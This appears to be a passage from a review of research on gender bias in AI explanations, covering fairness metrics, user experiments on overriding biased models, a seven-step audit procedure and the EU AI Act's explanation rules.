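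An earlier experiment on the same data did measure both. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained BERT's attention weights to match the human markings. Overlap with the markings rose from 0.13 to 0.54, far above ordinary BERT. The effect on fairness was mixed. Among posts that mention identity groups, the model became worse at telling toxic posts from normal ones, and its combined score across groups fell from 0.76 to 0.71. Another fairness score, which reflects how often a model misses toxic posts about these groups, improved from 0.76 to 0.84.

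### Explanations that change when fairness doesn't

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) studied judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Its model, LegalBERT, uses the facts of a case to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant says a state has violated.

Their intervention draws on a theory from psychology that people stereotype groups by how warm and competent those groups seem. A penalty in training pushes apart the model's internal representations of 38 pairs of opposites, such as "sincere" and "dishonest" or "capable" and "incapable". They hoped this would weaken stereotypes without requiring a list of groups to protect.

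The intervention didn't reduce the disparity between groups, and accuracy hardly changed. El Kacemi and colleagues measured how much the model's rate of predicting each article differed between two groups of documents, then averaged over seven articles. For gender, the average difference was 0.149 before the intervention and 0.156 after, well within the variation between training runs. But when the researchers kept only the top 1% of tokens by SHAP score and masked the rest, the predicted probability moved by 0.129 on average for the original model and 0.160 for the new one. This measure of the explanations' sufficiency got worse in all five training runs.

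An auditor needs both measures, because the explanation scores alone might wrongly suggest that the model's treatment of the groups had changed, while the disparity alone would not show the apparent decline in the explanations. Similarly, in Van den Bulck and colleagues' work on narratives, withholding gender and other protected attributes from GPT-4o-mini made its explanations for women less accurate.

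The decline in sufficiency may not be a real loss of faithfulness, though. Keeping the top 10% of tokens instead of 1% should bring the prediction closer to the one for the full text, but the probability moved almost as far for the original model (0.128) and further for the new one (0.180). The score may mostly reflect how each model responds to text that is almost all masks. The SHAP scores are also rough, because the software used only 128 altered versions of each text to score up to 512 tokens. And when El Kacemi and colleagues paired the same 76 words at random, sufficiency declined by a similar amount, so the effect isn't specific to stereotypes.

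The group labels are even weaker. The study puts a judgment in the protected gender group if it contains any of 40 words, including "he", "man" and "father" as well as "she", "woman" and "mother". The group contains 931 test documents, and only 69 fall outside it. The study therefore compares documents that mention gender with documents that don't, which might include a complaint by a company. It can't show whether the model treats women and men equally, or whether the intervention changed that. The ethnicity groups are less lopsided, at 136 and 864 documents, and show no improvement either, but they also depend on keywords.

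El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention never changed fairness, so they couldn't observe how a change in fairness affects explanations. They recommend repeating the test with a method known to reduce disparities, and taking group membership from the court's case records instead of the wording of the judgments.

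## Do explanations help people notice and correct gender bias?

Explanations help people notice gender bias when they show a model using gender directly. They help much less when the model uses a fact that correlates with gender. In the experiments so far, explanations have not made people better at spotting a model's mistakes, and in one experiment they made people's decisions less fair.

In most of these experiments, people see a model's recommendation and decide whether to follow it. Researchers can measure how fair people think the model is, how often they override it, and how fair the final decisions are. Researchers need to measure each of these separately, because someone can call a model unfair and still follow its advice.

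### Teacher or professor?

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies from *Bias in Bios* and decide whether each described a teacher or a professor. A third of the participants saw no explanation, a third saw LIME highlights on job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third saw highlights on words that predict gender, such as "she" and "husband". The highlights came from two simple classifiers, one trained only on the job-related words and the other only on the gendered words. The team chose biographies on which both classifiers gave the same answer, so all participants saw the same recommendations.

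Participants who saw job-related highlights rated the model's fairness 3.53 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.54 for those who saw gendered highlights. Both groups received the same recommendations with the same errors, so the job-related highlights made equally biased recommendations look fairer.

In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga found that the group with gendered highlights also overrode the model more often than the group with job-related ones, by 4.5 percentage points. But these participants were no better at choosing what to override. Compared with people who saw no highlights, they overrode significantly more of the correct recommendations but not significantly more of the incorrect ones. Accuracy was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related ones and 58.0% with gendered ones, with no significant differences.

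Participants who gave the model the lowest fairness rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who gave it the highest overrode 31%. Participants rated the model after the task, so they may have overridden it because it seemed unfair, or judged it unfair because they had often disagreed with it.

### Smaller gaps without better judgement

Without highlights, participants mistook 58.9% of the male teachers for professors, compared with 39.9% of the female teachers, a gap of 19.0 points. They mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the male professors, a gap of 19.3 points. Gendered highlights narrowed both gaps, the second to 9.7 points, while job-related highlights widened both.

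This looks like a success for gendered highlights, but it follows almost automatically from the choice of biographies. In 12 of the 14, the model called every man a professor and every woman a teacher, and it was wrong about half of them. The published error rates match the overall accuracy only if both cover just these 12. On that reading, people without highlights behaved as follows:

| Biographies (three of each) | Recommendation | Share overridden |
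| --- | --- | --- |
| Male professors | Professor (correct) | 21.9% |
| Male teachers | Professor (wrong) | 41.1% |
| Female teachers | Teacher (correct) | 39.9% |
| Female professors | Teacher (wrong) | 58.7% |

Someone who always followed the model would get every male teacher wrong and every female teacher right, a gap of 100 points. Someone who tossed a coin each time would get about half of each group wrong, which leaves no gap. In general, if people override a share $r$ of these 12 recommendations, the average of the two gaps is:

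$$\text{average gap} = 1 - 2r$$

The average of the last column is 40.4%, which gives the observed average gap of 19.2 points. For these biographies, the average gap measures only how often people overrode the model, regardless of which recommendations they overrode.

Schoeffer and colleagues also conclude that the gaps narrowed because the errors shifted, not because people got better at spotting mistakes. Overriding the model did little harm to accuracy here because the model was wrong half the time. If a model were right about 90% of people, overriding 40% of its recommendations at random would reduce accuracy to 58%.

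### A gendered word or a clue to gender

Readers can tell immediately that a model is using gender when "she" is highlighted, but a highlighted "dance" looks like an ordinary fact about the person. To object to it, they have to know that the word is more common in women's biographies and suspect that the model is using it as a sign of gender. Objecting is even harder if the word is also relevant to the decision. Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment can't separate people's responses to the two kinds of word, because their list of 214 gendered words included "dance", "art" and "engineering" as well as pronouns.

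In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) showed 350 people facts about loan applicants, along with a model's prediction of whether each would repay on time. Some participants saw the applicant's gender. Others instead saw a proxy for it, the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. The loans were real, but the researchers added the genders and universities and made women less likely to repay in the data, so that the model would learn a bias. Among the first ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay.

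Some participants saw a bar chart showing how much each fact counted for or against the applicant. The table shows the effect of adding this chart. "Acceptance" means predicting that the applicant will repay.

| Outcome | Gender shown | University shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of the model's fairness between genders (1 to 5) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Acceptance rate for women | −13 points | −7 points |
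| Acceptance rate for men | −4 points (not significant) | 0 points |
| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

People who saw a chart accepted fewer women than people who had no chart, whether the chart showed gender or the university. They noticed the bias only when the chart showed gender. Some of those who saw the university adopted the model's bias about colleges. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

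Participants' decisions were fairer than the model's in every condition, so the chart weakened a correction people were already making. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) also found that, on a real recruitment platform, recruiters searching by hand produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. An explanation that makes people follow a biased model more closely can therefore do harm even if it is accurate.

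The chart did raise accuracy slightly, by 4 points with gender and 2 with university. But Goyal and colleagues had to estimate who would repay, and their estimate included the link they had created between gender and repayment, so agreeing with the model's bias partly counted as accuracy.

When explanations openly showed gender, people overrode the model more often in the biography experiment but followed it more closely in the loan experiment. One possible reason is that the gendered highlights in the biographies gave readers no other grounds for the recommendation, while the loan chart also showed the applicant's job, state and loan size. Participants could dismiss the bar for gender and still find enough negative bars to reject a woman, and some wrote that they did this. Ordinary explanations also usually mix gender with other reasons, so the loan result may be a better guide to what happens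 in practice.

Explanations of a biased model may also lead people to make less fair decisions even after they lose access to the model. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on rental housing by Xinru Wang, Chen Liang and Ming Yin that found this effect.

### Telling people about the bias

After participants had judged ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told them all that the model accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% that US guidelines treat as a warning sign of discrimination. Some participants who saw universities also learned which colleges were mostly attended by women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

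Learning both facts led people without the bar chart to rate the model 0.42 lower on fairness, but it did not make their decisions significantly fairer. People with the chart rated the model 0.66 lower, their acceptance rate for women rose by 10 points, and the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates rose by 0.16.

Much of that improvement only reversed the harm the chart had caused. People who had the chart and both facts were better at recognising the bias than people who had none of this information, but their decisions were not significantly fairer. No group judged the second ten applicants without a warning, so some of the change could be due to practice or to the survey question about gender that everyone answered between the two rounds.

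A warning did not persuade every participant. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others struggled to remember which colleges were women's colleges.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, included the warning in the explanation itself. They asked 48 people to make parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. There was no real AI, so the team wrote the recommendations, making half of them wrong, and generated the charts from random numbers.

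Daish and colleagues calculated the absolute difference in each participant's accuracy between decisions about men and women, and between decisions about Black and white candidates. Both gaps were smallest with the charts, and they conclude that the charts improved fairness. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and an absolute gap based on fewer decisions tends to be larger by chance. The last column shows the average gap expected from an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, which is about the accuracy in all three conditions.

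| Condition | Decisions | Gap by sex (points) | Gap by race (points) | Expected by chance (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 8 | 24.5 | 26.6 | 27 |
| With recommendations | 16 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 19 |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 14 |

Chance alone would produce almost the same decline. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the number of decisions, but this calculation suggests the effect is large. The accuracy gaps are therefore not good evidence that the charts made anyone fairer.

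### When the reader belongs to the group

An explanation can also affect its readers unequally. *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied this for ethnicity, not gender. The researchers asked 283 people, standing in for content moderators, to judge 12 tweets that a version of RoBERTa had flagged as anti-Asian hate speech. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw LIME highlights, and others saw a counterfactual explanation, a slightly edited version of the tweet that the model would no longer flag. The researchers wrote these edits themselves because the automatic ones were poor.

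Participants rated six negative feelings before and after the task, for a total score between 6 and 30. With counterfactual explanations, the total rose by 4.1 points for Asian participants and 1.7 for the others. Asian participants also took less time, averaging 257 seconds compared with 349 for the others. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could save money by giving this work to the people it distresses most.

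The difference in distress is barely significant (p = 0.045), and the study tested five outcomes in three conditions, so the finding needs to be replicated. Nguyen and colleagues suggest running the same test on misogynistic posts, which would show whether explanations of those posts distress women more than men.

There is little evidence on whether women and men use explanations differently. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that men understood the model less well than women and relied on it less, but the study was not designed to test for gender differences. Goyal and colleagues found no significant link between participants' gender and their fairness ratings or decisions.

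### Do less accurate explanations for one gender cause harm?

No experiment appears to have given people explanations that were measurably less accurate for one gender and then recorded their decisions. Any harm from the gaps Dhaini and colleagues measured is therefore inferred, and Balagopalan and colleagues' estimate for law-school admissions came from a simulation.

The closest evidence is about accuracy and does not consider gender. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that unfaithful explanations reduced people's trust in a moderately accurate system, while faithful ones did not. If the same happened with explanations that were less faithful for women, users might override more recommendations about women, including correct ones. But if the unfaithful explanations looked convincing, users might accept more wrong recommendations about women.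 We would need an experiment to know which effect is stronger.

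## What should be checked before an explanation is relied on?

The most important check is whether gender changes the model's decisions. An explanation can't establish this on its own, and without a separate test, nobody can tell whether an explanation that leaves gender out is accurate or incomplete. The seven steps below are ordered so that later ones can use the results of earlier ones. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole, but each step addresses a problem that affected at least one of the studies above.

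### 1. Decide what the explanation is for

An auditor needs to know who will use an explanation, and for what, before judging which of its faults matter. A developer looking for a fault in a classifier can work with a long list of scores, but a rejected applicant needs a few reasons in plain language. Dhaini and colleagues advise practitioners to decide which qualities matter most for their use and to measure those separately for each group.

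| Quality | What a gender gap would mean | Who should worry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | The explanations reflect the model's real reasons less accurately for one gender | Everyone |
| Simplicity | The explanations are harder to follow for one gender | Lay readers, and developers much less |
| Stability | Small changes to the text alter the explanations more for one gender | Anyone whose data contain errors or might be manipulated |

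Dhaini and colleagues don't link stability to a particular kind of reader. The last entry follows from their point that unstable explanations are more vulnerable to noisy data and deliberate attacks.

They also want end-users, such as doctors, to be aware that explanations may be worse for one gender. This is hard to act on because a doctor reading one patient's explanation can't tell whether it is a bad one, and the direction of the gap varies from model to model. Test results for the system the doctor uses would be more useful, such as how often its explanations give the wrong main factor for women and for men.

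### 2. Swap the gender, then swap only the name

The auditor makes a woman's and a man's version of each real case, checks that they differ only in gender, and runs the model on both. Comparing the two outputs directly measures the effect of gender, which a faithful explanation would have to reflect.

A second test replaces each name with another of the same gender, because any change of name can flip a decision. Both tests need many names, so that the effect of one unusual name isn't mistaken for an effect of gender.

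A hypothetical company screens résumés with a language model that writes reasons for every decision, and none of the reasons mentions gender. An auditor prepares 1,000 pairs of résumés, each pair being the same résumé with a woman's name and with a man's name, drawn at random from long lists. The model makes the same decision on both versions in 910 pairs, accepts only the woman in 60 and accepts only the man in 30. Women's acceptance rate is 3 percentage points higher. McNemar's statistic is $(60-30)^2/90 = 10$, which gives a p-value of about 0.002.

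The auditor should also report a 95% confidence interval, which shows how large or small the true gap could plausibly be. For $n$ pairs, with $b$ flips in women's favour and $c$ in men's, it is approximately:

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

The table adds two other possible results.

| Pairs | Only the woman accepted | Only the man accepted | Gap (points) | 95% interval (points) | McNemar's statistic | p |
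| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 60 | 30 | 3 | 1.1 to 4.9 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 6 | 3 | 3 | −2.9 to 8.9 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 45 | 0 | −1.9 to 1.9 | 0 | 1 |

When 1,000 pairs split 60 to 30, chance is a poor explanation for the imbalance, so gender must have affected some of the decisions. The model's written reasons are incomplete because they never mention this effect.

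Gender need not have caused all 90 flips. Suppose that replacing each woman's name with another woman's flips 60 decisions. Then about 60 of the flips would have happened with any change of name, roughly 30 in each direction, and gender would account for the other 30, all in women's favour. On these assumptions, a rejected man whose female version was accepted has about an even chance of having lost the job interview because of his gender. The weaknesses listed in his explanation may be real, but he shouldn't assume they are the whole reason. If the explanations always disclosed gender's influence, they would mention it in about a third of the flipped pairs, but they mentioned it in none.

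Gender may have had an effect even in the 910 pairs where the decision didn't flip, by changing an applicant's score without moving it across the threshold. If the system produces scores, the auditor should compare those too.

With only 100 pairs and the same rates, the auditor can't tell whether gender had an influence. (The p-value of 0.32 is rough with so few flips, and an exact calculation gives 0.51.) The true gap could be anywhere from almost 9 points in women's favour to almost 3 in men's. It would be wrong to claim that the explanations leave out a real influence of gender, or to cite the lack of any mention of gender as evidence that it played no part. Reading the explanations more closely won't help. The audit needs more pairs, about 780 for an 80% chance of a significant result if the true rates are 6% and 3%.

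An even split of 45 to 45 in 1,000 pairs is more reassuring because it makes an average gap of more than about 2 points unlikely. Reasons that don't mention gender are then at least consistent with the decisions. But opposite preferences in different occupations could still cancel out in the average.

Where the correct answers are known, the auditor should also compare error rates between groups, because a model that is barely affected by swapping the group in a text can still make more errors on one group than another. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on comments and on copies with the racial group swapped. The average effect of a swap fell from 3.2 points to 0.5. However, the model missed different shares of the toxic comments about Black people and about white people, and that gap rose from about 10 points to about 18.

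### 3. Compare several attribution methods

If the explanation highlights words, the auditor can check the highlights against the results of the gender swaps. For each attribution method, the auditor tests whether the texts in which "she" or "he" gets a high score are also the ones in which a gender swap changes the model's output most. The auditor has to do this on the model being audited, because the best method for BERT was not the best for Qwen3-4B.

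The auditor should choose the method on one half of the pairs and confirm the choice on the other half. Wang and colleagues tested 16 variants, and the best of 16 will look better than it is because its score is partly luck. Fixing the method in advance also prevents a developer from trying methods until one gives "she" a low score.

If methods that passed this test disagree about a pronoun in a particular text, swapping the pronoun in that text gives better evidence than taking a vote among the methods.

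### 4. Measure the gap in explanation quality within pairs

To check whether explanation quality differs by gender, the auditor should score the explanations for the woman's and the man's version of each text, subtract one score from the other, and report the average difference with a confidence interval. Subtracting within each pair removes the variation between texts, which can otherwise hide a gap.

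Suppose an audit covers 320 pairs, about the size of a GECO test set, and comprehensiveness is 0.02 higher on average for the men's versions. The standard deviation is 0.25 for the scores but only 0.10 for the differences within pairs.

| Analysis | Average gap | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women's and men's scores as separate groups | 0.02 | −0.019 to 0.059 |
| Differences within pairs | 0.02 | 0.009 to 0.031 |

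Only the paired analysis establishes that there is a gap. It also shows that the gap is small, which a p-value would not. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter. Real women and men can't be paired like this, so comparing them requires a test for separate groups, and differences in their circumstances may explain the result.

An audit with several metrics also needs a correction for multiple testing. Van den Bulck and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with a threshold of $0.05 \times k/m$. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones.

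For example, seven metrics might give p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.030, 0.041, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80. Four of these are below 0.05, but their limits are 0.007, 0.014, 0.021 and 0.029, so only 0.003 and 0.012 remain significant.

If the developer can retrain the model, the auditor should repeat the measurement on several training runs, since retraining can reverse a gap.

### 5. Look at the output for gender-neutral text

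Before interpreting a gender gap in comprehensiveness or a similar metric, the auditor should remove the gendered words from the test texts and record the model's output. A classifier that defaults to "male" when those words are missing can produce a gap even when every explanation is perfect.

The problem also affects tasks that don't predict gender. In the Leeds biography, deleting the pronoun changes the probability of "nurse" by 0.25 for the woman and 0.15 for the man, so a deletion test will give "she" a higher importance score than "he".

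An auditor should try more than one neutral version of the text, such as one that replaces a gendered word with "the applicant" and another that deletes it. If the gap in explanation quality depends on which version the auditor uses, the gap is due more to the test than to the explanations. Where the correct words are known, as in GECO, the auditor can avoid this problem by checking whether the explanation highlights them.

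### 6. Check written reasons against known facts

A fluent explanation can be wrong about the facts, so the auditor needs something to compare it with. For explanation narratives, the auditor can check the stated facts, the direction of their effects and their order of importance against the SHAP scores and the applicant's profile.

The sample should include cases where the correct explanation is surprising. In the German loan data, no checking account, no known savings and a "critical" credit history each counted in an applicant's favour. GPT-4o-mini never described these facts correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. An audit of applicants with ordinary profiles could have missed this difference between the models.

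Explanations of refusals with no obvious reason are also worth checking. For a third of the Portuguese students in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study, the three most important facts all pointed towards passing, but the random forest still assigned the student to remedial classes. In these cases, Mistral Large and Ministral 14B presented favourable facts as risks. For example, they wrote that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past".

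The auditor should also check whether an explanation gives reasons that the decision cannot have been based on. GPT-4o-mini mentioned health in 28% of the narratives for students in poor health, compared with 2% of those for other students. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the outcome, even though the random forest had no information about it and the prompt stated this. The same check would catch a narrative that gave gender as a reason for a decision made without it.

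Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend auditing narratives separately from the model that made the decision, using all three versions of the prompt (gender disclosed, withheld and swapped). This audit does not check whether the SHAP scores are correct, so a narrative can pass and still mislead the reader if the scores are wrong.

An institution that wants to keep applicants' data private may prefer a small language model that it can run on its own computers. This gives it a particular reason to check the facts, because the small models in the study made far more mistakes than the expensive commercial ones.

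The auditor can check the claims in a chain of thought against the résumé, even though there are no SHAP scores to compare them with. The auditor can also compare the model's reasons for the two versions of an application, which shows that it treated Christopher and Christina Taylor's SAT score differently. Swapping in another name of the same gender would show how often the model's reasoning changes like this even when the gender stays the same.

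### 7. Record what was not tested

Most of the studies above leave out non-binary people, though readers tend to take "no bias found" as applying to everyone. An audit could include non-binary people by adding a third version of each résumé with "(They/them)" after the name. Gender-neutral text is not a substitute, because a model may interpret "they" as a person of unstated gender or as several people.

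The record should also include the languages, occupations, prompts and model version, and whether the audit covered groups defined by more than one trait, such as older women. Van den Bulck and colleagues used one prompt template, in English, and warn against treating a lack of significant gaps as an endorsement of a model.

For the 45 to 45 split, a useful record might read: "We compared women's and men's versions of 1,000 English résumés for IT jobs. We can't rule out average gaps below 2 points. We did not test non-binary applicants or other occupations."

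### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers explanations of "high-risk" systems in two articles. Article 13 governs what the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, must tell the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 86 governs what the deployer must tell the person affected. Annex III of the Act names high-risk uses, which include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review.

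The European Commission's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. "When appropriate", they must also describe its performance for specific groups of people. A provider might therefore have to report that a screening system is less accurate for women, but the article doesn't mention differences in the quality of explanations.

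The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it elsewhere. The article doesn't require SHAP scores or any other technical method.

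The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the part of the AI Act that contains Article 13, but not the part that contains Article 86. Some papers give August 2026 as the start date for all the high-risk rules, which is now out of date.

| Provision | Who must act | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 13 | Provider | 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
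| Article 86 | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

An online guide to the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, also gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, so people have formally had the right to an explanation since then. The right's practical reach is uncertain because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027.

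The Omnibus also states that the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this could allow a bank with a credit-scoring system from 2026 to refuse to give an explanation under Article 86, though regulators or courts may reject that reading. For systems intended for public authorities, the Omnibus requires compliance by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

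The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process especially sensitive personal data to detect bias, under strict safeguards. The Omnibus also helps auditors by extending this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. EU data protection law doesn't class gender as especially sensitive data, so the change matters mostly for audits that combine gender with ethnicity or health.

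### Should the law require equally good explanations?

Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 requires explanations to be equally good for women and men. Van den Bulck and colleagues criticise Article 86 for ignoring differences between groups, and Dhaini and colleagues want regulators to explicitly require fair explanations, alongside fair models and data.

Dhaini and colleagues also warn developers that using explanation methods with gender disparities could breach the Act's transparency rules. That might happen if the explanations for one gender were so poor that a deployer couldn't interpret the system's output, but the Act's text doesn't make a disparity a breach in itself.

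Individual complaints under Article 86 seem a more direct route. Suppose an employer's explanation gives a woman's work experience as a reason for refusing her a promotion, when it had counted in her favour. She could argue that the explanation is not meaningful, without having to show that men get better ones. The European consumer organisation BEUC interprets the right to an explanation broadly, arguing in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. Article 86 itself doesn't set that standard.

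A rule requiring explanations to be of equal quality for women and men would be hard to write well. Equally useless explanations would satisfy it, and perfect explanations could fail it if the regulator measured quality by comprehensiveness and the classifier had a default answer. A minimum standard of accuracy for each group, checked against known facts, would at least rule out explanations that are equally bad for everyone.
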